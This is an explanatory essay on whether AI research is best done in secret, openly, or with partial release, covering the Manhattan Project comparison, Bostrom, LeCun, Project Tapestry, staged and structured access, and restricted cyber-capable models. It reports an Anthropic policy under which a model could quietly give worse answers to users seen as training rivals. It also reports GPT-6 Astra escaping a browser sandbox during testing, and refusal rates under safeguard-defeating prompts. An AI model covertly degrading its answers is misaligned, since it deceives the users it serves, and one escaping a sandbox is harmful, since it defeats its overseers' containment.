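Supporters of a central project can try to design new checks before the project exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government develops AGI under its direct control and proposes seven safety features for such a project. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that hardly anyone had worked on how to organise one, although he thought the most important open question was whether it would be competent.

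Gibbons also notes that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use. Her main concern with AI is that people might use a model maliciously after a company has released it, for example to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. A president who controlled a secret project could decide whether to release its model, but would have no such control over a comparable model that someone else had already published.

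## The case for open research by many independent groups

Supporters of open research doubt that any single project, secret or public, would be the fastest way to advanced AI. Their argument has four premises, and different people defend different ones:

1. AI research has no single agreed goal and no finished science behind it.
2. Its inputs are knowledge, data and computers that anyone with enough money can buy, and none of them is as hard to get as enriched uranium.
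3. When more people can see a result, they combine it with other results and find its errors sooner.
4. People who work in secret cut themselves off from outside ideas, and their secrets leak anyway.

Supporters conclude that if all this is true, researchers who share their work will outpace those who hide it. Many also object on moral and political grounds to letting a few people control AI, and that objection would apply even if secrecy were faster.

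### An unfinished science

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by historian of science Joseph Martin and philosopher of science Marta Halina, was a response to people who wanted a crash programme for AI. One of them was Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which later released the fully open OLMo models. Some of the five differences Martin and Halina found have held up better than others.

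Martin and Halina first argue that AI lacked the scientific foundation the Manhattan Project had. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic and nuclear research behind them, and the bomb project needed very little new physics. AI researchers in 2019 could not explain how animals reason flexibly about the world, let alone how a machine might, so a crash programme would have been a much riskier investment. Researchers still have no such theory, but its absence has so far been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina expected. Developers have made language models far more capable without it, largely by training bigger models on more data and refining known methods.

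The bomb's makers also had a clear technical problem, and of the differences from AGI research, this one has held up best. They knew that enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, would explode, and they had to work out how to produce the material and pack it together. Nobody can describe AGI that clearly. Scientists who study animal minds still argue about which tests reveal general intelligence, and AI researchers now have the same argument. A government could choose narrower goals with obvious measures of success, such as facial recognition or missile guidance, but it would then have many separate projects and no use for a single crash programme.

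The war also concentrated talent. Refugee physicists from Central Europe joined a young generation of American scientists, and the government could recruit almost everyone it needed. AI researchers in 2019 worked for many employers with different aims. That has partly changed. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that many of the field's most talented people now work in a few closed laboratories. But those laboratories still compete with one another, and their staff can resign.

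Martin and Halina's point about money holds up least well today, because private companies now spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project without a war or a government order. They put the project's $2 billion at about $30 billion in the prices of their day, and thought only a wealthy state could spend so much on one technical goal, probably only in wartime. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. Martin and Halina could imagine the whole world spending as much on AI as the Manhattan Project cost, over several decades.

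The last difference between the Manhattan Project and AI research is how much fear drove them. Allied scientists thought Germany had a head start on the bomb, and no worry about AI in 2019 came close to that. American officials now talk about China with some of the same urgency, as Jay Clayton did when he took over the Super Intelligence Force, but Congress has not yet funded AI research at a level that reflects it.

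Martin and Halina also found one similarity, in what happens after the scientists succeed. In 1945, physicists in Chicago urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb as a weapon, and predicted much of the arms race that followed. The government bombed Japan anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have just as little say over how states use their work, since several governments already see AI as a source of military power. Open publication would not solve this problem, because scientists who publish a method have no say in what strangers do with it, while those in a secret project can at least appeal to the officials in charge.

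Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people argued over who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. Their argument is against a crash programme, however, so a reader could accept all of it and still want some AI research kept secret.

### Cheap ideas and expensive models

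In March 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen reduced the premise about inputs to a slogan: "AI isn't nukes, it's math." *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker over open vs. closed AI* (Confino, 2024) reported the remark as part of an online quarrel.

The slogan is half right, in that it is harder to keep newcomers out of AI than out of nuclear weapons. Much of the bomb's physics was also published in journals, but chips are easier to get than bomb material, because companies sell them for ordinary purposes and a government cannot treat every buyer as a suspect. However, training a frontier model takes a great many chips at once. Konwinski, who wants open research, grants that training a new one costs billions of dollars and that computing power on this scale is getting harder to obtain.

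People who call AI research cheap usually mean small-scale work, such as a graduate student inventing a better training method and testing it on a small model with a few rented chips. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientific advocate of openness, describes a poor student at a remote university who publishes an idea but cannot afford to try it on a large dataset. Someone with more money reads the paper and runs the test. The student's work is cheap because another organisation pays for the large-scale test, and that organisation also learns whether the method still works at full size.

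A thousand small groups could produce most of the new ideas in AI while three or four companies built all the best models. LeCun himself said in 2024 that only a few companies could properly train a base model, the general model that others then adapt. The premise about inputs supports wide participation in research, but it gives little reason to think the participants could build a frontier model themselves.

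### What LeCun thinks publication does

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company began giving away its Llama models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun argues that other scientists have to be able to repeat a result, challenge it and try to do better, because otherwise researchers fool themselves. He has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories and look amazing because nobody had checked them.

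He also thinks published results spread fast. By his account, nearly every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used deep learning within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. Researchers also shared their software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, free tools for building and training models, so each group could start from the previous group's working code. Konwinski makes a similar point about safety, which he equates with error correction.

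LeCun thinks companies have their own reasons to publish. A discovery may take 20 years to reach a product, and scientists want some recognition sooner. Managers can also learn from outside reviewers which of their teams are doing good work. He claims that famously secretive companies struggle to build first-rate AI research groups. That claim is hard to reconcile with Konwinski's account of talent collecting in closed laboratories. High pay and access to chips may now matter more to many researchers than the freedom to publish.

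Most of this applies to science in general. LeCun's prediction about AGI also relies on his view that AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. He wants "world models", which predict how the world will change in response to an action, and he doubts that larger language models will be able to do this. He says that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas" for a problem this hard, and that if a group can solve a problem in secret, it was probably not that difficult.

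Many people in the industry think the main ideas already exist and the rest is scale and engineering. If they are right, LeCun's argument becomes much weaker, because he accepts that publication helps basic research most. He says that work closer to a product depends on details of one company's equipment that would not fit in a paper anyway, and that a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors stops publishing. His own start-up, AMI Labs, may already have reached that point, if ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, is accurate.

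LeCun scorns teams of ten who claim they will build AGI in secret within a few years, but a national programme would employ thousands. Its scientists could check one another's results, much as Oppenheimer's senior staff did at their weekly colloquia, so the programme would get some of the benefits of openness without telling outsiders anything. It would still miss whatever only outsiders knew, and LeCun argues that nobody can tell in advance who will have that knowledge.

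### Leaks and short leads

LeCun also doubts that secrecy would last. Asked about a Manhattan-style effort in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he replied that AI will advance continuously and that any breakthrough will spread very quickly. Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Competitors who know that something works will put in the time to copy it, even without the details.

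His example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. He says others reproduced it within three months without particularly detailed information. But DeepMind had described AlphaGo's design in the journal *Nature* before that match, so the case is better evidence of how fast researchers copy published work than of leaks.

Silicon Valley is also weak evidence of how well a state project would keep its secrets. Employees there can leave for a competitor, and LeCun credits the region's success to this movement. The vetted staff Aschenbrenner describes, working on a guarded site, would have far less freedom to move. Los Alamos leaked too, but to Soviet spies, and most physicists elsewhere learned nothing useful until after the war.

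Secrecy can also be useful even if it is temporary. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could decide a war, keeping secrets for two years might be enough. LeCun instead expects AI to improve gradually, with no one far ahead and defenders having systems about as good as those behind each new threat. They could agree on how fast secrets leak and still disagree about secrecy, because they differ over how much a short lead matters.

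### Reading without publishing

A laboratory that keeps its own research secret can still read what others publish. Suppose open researchers publish 100 useful ideas in a year and a closed laboratory produces ten. The open groups can each use 100 ideas, and the closed laboratory can use 110. If working in secret halves the laboratory's own output, it can still use 105.

The closed laboratory could fall behind in other ways. Its staff might misunderstand published work because they cannot discuss their own problems with the people who wrote it. Managers who divide the work into compartments, as Groves did, might keep a useful idea from the team that needs it. Or the laboratory might lose a year to an error that an outside reviewer would have caught. Each of these is plausible, but for the laboratory to fall behind, the harm would have to outweigh both its private ideas and any advantage it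 has in chips.

If the open groups respond by no longer publishing, each is left with its own few ideas and the whole field slows down. A field in which everyone publishes can progress faster than one in which everyone is secretive, even though a single secretive group still outpaces the open groups around it. LeCun's reasons support this comparison between whole fields much better than they support a forecast that open groups will overtake a closed competitor that reads all their papers.

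### Who should control AI

Andreessen coined his slogan in an argument that began over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, one of the company's founders, had sued it for abandoning its original mission, and the investor Vinod Khosla defended OpenAI. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla answered, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI mattered even more to national security, because the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

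Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he argued, OpenAI would need security clearances, constant surveillance of its staff and armed guards around the clock. He thought its actual security was so weak that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug memory sticks into laptops, and he assumed that China was downloading the American laboratories' research and code every night. He then called the premise absurd. He said that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source groups should be free to work on AI, and that governments should not nationalise it.

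This works quite well as a reply to Khosla, because he was not proposing armed guards for the company in which his firm had invested $50 million. He did agree that the government should help the leading laboratories with security. But Aschenbrenner starts from almost the same description of weak security and concludes that the state should provide armed guards. To answer him, Andreessen has to argue that AI is not very dangerous, and he offered little support for that beyond the remark that every important new technology sets off a moral panic. Andreessen also had money at stake, because his firm had backed Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

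LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called control of those assistants by a few companies "a much bigger danger than everything else". No assistant can seem neutral to everyone, so he wants many of them, for the same reason democracies want a varied press. Open weights would make that possible. He mentioned an Indian project to make Llama 2 speak the country's 22 official languages, and a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal in their own languages.

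This argument requires only that open models be good enough that people will use them, not that they be the best. It is also compatible with a government funding frontier research while others publish. But an official who agreed with Aschenbrenner that frontier weights should be treated as a state secret could not accept LeCun's remedy.

By November 2026 LeCun was attacking his opponents' motives. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes him accusing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers to get open models outlawed and keep control himself. LeCun compared this to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic, a story that historians partly dispute. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His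 stated worry is that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public, which is true whatever his motives are.

Konwinski is more sympathetic to the other side. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he thinks many leaders of the closed laboratories mean well. But he objects that nobody gave them the authority to decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to a user who seemed to be using them to train a competing system. The policy itself troubled Konwinski less than the company's assumption that it was entitled to adopt it. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained.

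He wants a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, the best available models and professional support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it to the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use. The internet is a good example of open technology but an odd example of independence from the state, since the Pentagon paid for much of the early work. Copying a protocol also costs almost nothing, so the internet's founders didn't have to raise billions of dollars for each new version.

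Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. That is a reasonable hope for a research institute, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction that open exchange will outpace secret work.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun is now chief science adviser to an attempt to share the cost of a frontier model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026. It wants institutions in many countries to train one model together while each keeps its own data. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, which describes a planning meeting of about 30 people in Paris in May, sets out a repeating cycle:

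1. Every participating site receives the same base model.
2. Each site trains its copy further on its own data and computers.
3. The sites send back the changes in the model's weights and keep the data.
4. The project reviews the changes and merges them into the base model.
5. Every site receives the new base model, and the cycle starts again.

In the simplest kind of merging, the new value of each weight is

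*w*′ = *w* + *a*₁(*w*₁ − *w*) + *a*₂(*w*₂ − *w*) + …

where *w* is the old value, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the values after training at the first and second sites, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the sites' shares, which add up to 1. If a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites with equal shares move it to 0.54 and 0.48, the merged value is 0.51.

In addition to averaging, Tapestry's designers plan to keep a history of contributions, as open-source programmers do with code, so that reviewers can reject a site's changes or remove them later. Removing changes will be difficult after several cycles because other sites will have trained on top of them. The weights can also reveal something about the data used to train them, and the AI Alliance's technical site for *Project Tapestry* lists a working group assigned to study this leakage.

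Each participant may also adapt the base model to its needs and own the result. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that no partner should lose access because another organisation changed its strategy. People who build on a company's open-weight models lack this protection. They can keep the weights they have downloaded, but the company may decide not to release the next version.

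The plan also partly addresses the problem of closed laboratories that read others' research but publish none of their own. The AI Alliance expects future progress to depend on industrial records, scientific data and minority-language material that institutions will not hand to a central developer. A competitor could read Tapestry's papers and still not have that data, although it could offer to buy some of it. But this advantage depends on keeping much of the training data private, even though Tapestry shares its code, findings and base model widely.

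The first results came on 1 September 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only model weights. The partners were BharatGen, an Indian national AI programme, and Monash University in Australia, with other sites in Sydney and Virginia. Training at each site continued when another disconnected.

Some findings were discouraging. Halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging is easy with a small model but would be harder with one the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, because the sites would have to exchange updates over long distances. The Indian site, which had better hardware than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. In a separate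 experiment, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

These experiments show that organisations in different countries can train a model together without moving their data. They don't yet show that such a group can build a better model than one company with all its chips in one place. Tapestry plans to start from an existing open-weight model, so another developer will have paid for the expensive first training run. The project aimed to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It hopes to begin a frontier-scale effort in the summer of 2027 or later, if it can find enough computing power, data and money.

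## The case for publishing some AI work and withholding the rest

Project Tapestry shares its model but not its partners' data. Supporters of a middle position think every developer should decide what to share separately for each part of its work. They would publish a safety technique but withhold the weights of a model that can break into computer networks. Bostrom set out much of the reasoning in 2017. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI applied a version of this approach by limiting their models' strongest hacking abilities to selected users.

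### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

Bostrom finds nearly every kind of openness desirable in the short run. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so free release spreads existing methods at almost no cost. He expected only a small gain from more openness, because so much AI research was already public when he wrote.

Research also needs funding, and a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on making them. It would still have some reasons to invest. Copying an idea takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. The company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company profits from a new extraction method because it owns the ore. Openness also helps with hiring, as LeCun argues.

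Bostrom therefore distinguishes a rule that pushes all developers towards openness from one laboratory's decision to publish. The rule could speed up progress or slow it down, and he doesn't guess which. He thinks a single laboratory that publishes its work probably speeds up progress, especially if the work is theoretical. But he also cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free discoveries drive out so much private research that growth slows.

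He worries about AI that matches or surpasses people at everything. The control problem, as he calls it, would be getting such a system to do what its developers intend. The political problem would be ensuring that whoever commands it uses it for the common good.

Publication could make the control problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leader is ahead only in compute and data. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system works. With a lead of nine months, it can do this and still finish first. If publication has cut the lead to three months, a less careful rival could launch a system three months before the controls are ready. Safety methods can also reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a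 comfortable lead can use it without being overtaken. Having more laboratories near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

He gives this more weight than any effect on the speed of progress, which he expects to be modest. How much speed matters depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal from getting superintelligence sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

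Closer competition has mixed political effects. It makes it less likely that a small group will capture all the benefits, one of Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI, but it also makes worldwide coordination harder. If some future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, each additional group that can build it raises the chance that someone will use it. Many AI systems might keep one another in check, but Bostrom points out that open development would encourage laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems could all share a flaw.

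He is also unsure whom openness would favour. If hardware is the main constraint, equal access to algorithms gives the most influence to the governments and companies that can buy the most chips. If only one insight is missing, a small group that finds it could add it to everyone else's published work and win. Current spending on chips makes it look more likely that hardware is the main constraint, in which case publishing algorithms spreads power less than its supporters hope.

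He sees outside help with safety as the main long-run benefit. A developer soon finds out if its system performs badly, but can go on believing that an unsafe system is safe. Outsiders who don't share the developer's optimism should therefore improve safety work more than they improve performance.

### A different answer for each kind of openness

For scientific papers and source code, Bostrom's answer depends on timing. Anything a laboratory publishes long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. A laboratory could publish at first and stop when the final stage approaches. But he notes that many people want openness so that nobody can monopolise AI, and a laboratory that is free to close at the critical moment gives them no assurance of that. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when he wrote, but the company had moved away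 from it by the time it released GPT-4. Timing is also hard to judge from outside, because a method becomes worth hiding from competitors at about the same time as it becomes powerful enough to worry about.

He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal much else. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly as safety research. Developers across the industry later used it to turn language models into useful chatbots.

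Openness about capabilities has both benefits and risks. It gives the public and officials time to prepare, and may draw more money into safety research when the danger is real. But it can also make competitors hurry, and it would show a government when and where to step in if it wanted to nationalise the leading project. Publishing the science and code makes nationalisation harder, because one state can't easily take over work spread across many countries.

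Bostrom generally welcomes openness about an organisation's goals and governance. A laboratory that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. He suggests that developers could make promises to share success more believable by owning stock in one another or running joint ventures.

He doesn't treat weights as a separate category. This is the largest gap in his analysis today, because publishing weights gives everyone a capability that is ready to use. Developers have since tried two main ways to manage that.

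### Staged release and structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it first published only a version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and studied misuse with outside researchers between releases.

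OpenAI concluded in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that people considered the model's text fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The delay may have been unnecessary, since GPT-2 was weak by later standards. It was also short-lived, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement.

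Staged release ends with the weights public, and the developer can't take them back. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and let people use the model through its own computers. The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He thought the debate over publication had treated AI too much as information, which a developer either releases or keeps. An AI model is also a tool that people can use without having a copy. The developer has to limit what users can do with it and stop them from bypassing the limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane argued that this works best when the model runs in the cloud, where the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut off a user.

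The drawback is that everyone outside the company needs its permission, and scientists may be unable to repeat an experiment once the company has retired the model.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic used both methods for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

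Participants could use Mythos for defensive work such as scanning their own code and testing their systems for weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

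In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the original partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That shows they made use of their head start, although finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Nobody knows how many attackers would have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

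Access has become wider and cheaper since then. By November Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and life scientists, with prices starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. A developer can offer one model on two sets of terms only while it keeps the weights private.

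### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice in September. Its safety rules class a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach that level. In one test, Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

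OpenAI released Astra with safeguards and initially limited access to its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing security programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

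Both companies now have formal tiers of access. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. The table gives the terms as of November 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations; adults with a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models, but Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards |
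| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations that pass stricter checks | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations; individuals such as independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs | Mythos and other models, with safeguards adjusted for this tier |
| Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations that use Anthropic's programming interface or enterprise plan | The same models, with safeguards adjusted for each tier |

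Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share or resell their access. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. In September OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber work to Blue users after the alpha test, but in November it was still working on the extension. An independent bug hunter could therefore apply to Anthropic for Mythos but had no direct way to apply for Astra with reduced safeguards.

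### Anthropic's position on open weights

These arrangements don't affect a model whose weights are already public. In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined.

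In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He said he opposed a blanket ban because it would not address either of his main fears. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argued that it doesn't matter whether such a model has open weights, and that the most dangerous one might be a secret model made only for China's army and security services.

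His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model will act against its developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may increase this risk because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But banning American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

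Anthropic instead supports these measures:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks the tests would have to be worldwide, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

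Amodei agreed with much of the Nvidia letter, including that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years. He wants tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous.

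### Who gains from the middle position

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when governments scrutinise open ones more closely, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out a few days before Amodei's statement. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep smaller rivals out. Restricted releases also benefit companies commercially. OpenAI sees selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos.

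Amodei's opposition to a ban doesn't fully answer this. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and rules against distillation protect Anthropic's product. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict even independently built models. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but its effect would depend heavily on the test. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. If a test required safeguards to survive such attempts, closed models could pass while nearly every highly capable open model failed, which would effectively ban open models at the frontier.

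Supporters of the middle position can reply that a company may profit from a claim that is true. Nobody can recall published weights, even if a company that says so benefits from keeping its own private. Bostrom argued for partial openness as an academic, years before either company had a restricted model to sell. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own point to a significant advance in hacking ability, and urges officials to treat it as a national security risk. Nvidia, on the other side, has an interest too, because it sells the chips that people need to run open models. It gains from those models much as Bostrom's mining company gains from a better way to extract ore. Commercial interests also don't predict everyone's behaviour. Google and OpenAI both signed Nvidia's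 letter even though they sell closed models, but signing it didn't oblige them to publish any weights.

This is a good answer to the charge that the danger is invented, but a weaker defence of letting the sellers decide how much danger is acceptable and which customers to trust. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to host large projects like Glasswing. Seven months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still running their own access programmes and deciding which applicants to approve.

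## Whether many groups can afford frontier research

Anthropic and OpenAI can limit access to their strongest models only because few others can build an equivalent. The number of groups that can afford to do AI research depends on the kind of research. Testing a new idea on a small model can cost a few hundred dollars in compute. Two Chinese companies whose models are close to the best from a few months earlier spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a year. Building a model that surpasses all existing ones costs billions of dollars.

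### Testing an idea on a small model

The rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6*ND* makes it easy to price a small experiment. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, turn operations into dollars like this:

cost = *C* / (*s* × *u* × 3,600) × *p*

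where *s* is the chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and *p* is the price of renting the chip for an hour. They use a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, a fraction between 0.15 and 0.35 for pretraining, and a price between $1.50 and $3. With *u* at 0.25 and *p* at $2, the small experiment takes about 135 chip-hours and costs $270. A student who needed a hundred runs to compare a new method with an old one would spend about $27,000.

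Universities can afford sums like that, though not always comfortably. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and about one in ten had access to Nvidia's H100, the chip that companies were then buying by the tens of thousands. They also found that careful programming can considerably reduce the computing needed. The developers of Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion weights, had used 64 chips for three days, but four chips could reproduce the model in 18 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the four-chip run would cost about $3,500.

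Published weights also help people with little money. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A student can therefore study a fairly capable model at home that they could not have trained.

The difficulty is finding out whether a result from a small model still holds in a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some of the best methods, including the transformer, save more compute as models get bigger. A small experiment can make such a method look mediocre, and can make a useless one look promising. A company with a hundred thousand chips can test the method in a large model. This is one reason universities invent methods more often than they build well-known models. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

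Governments could buy academics more computing power. In January 2023, a US task force proposed a shared national facility for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI spent more than ten times that annual amount on research and development compute in 2024.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that a small budget can produce a strong model is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported as the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

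The number is believable. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database. To finish in 2.664 million hours, each chip had to run at about 35% of the top speed that Denain and Wu use. That takes good engineering but is quite achievable, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, which runs faster.

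But the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. It prices the chips as if they were rented, so it doesn't show how much money DeepSeek needed before it could start. The model that alarmed stock markets in January 2025 was R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to reason through problems before answering. DeepSeek later put the cost of this additional training at $294,000.

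Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it spent on experiments, but two comparable companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the companies' released models accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or roughly $32 million and $27 million. If DeepSeek's final run was a similar share of V3's development compute, that compute cost between $25 million and $46 million in total.

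That is a rough guess from two companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. Still, a company that wants to stay close behind the leaders apparently has to pay for far more than one training run. It must also pay its researchers, although Epoch AI estimates that junior ones earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, against about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

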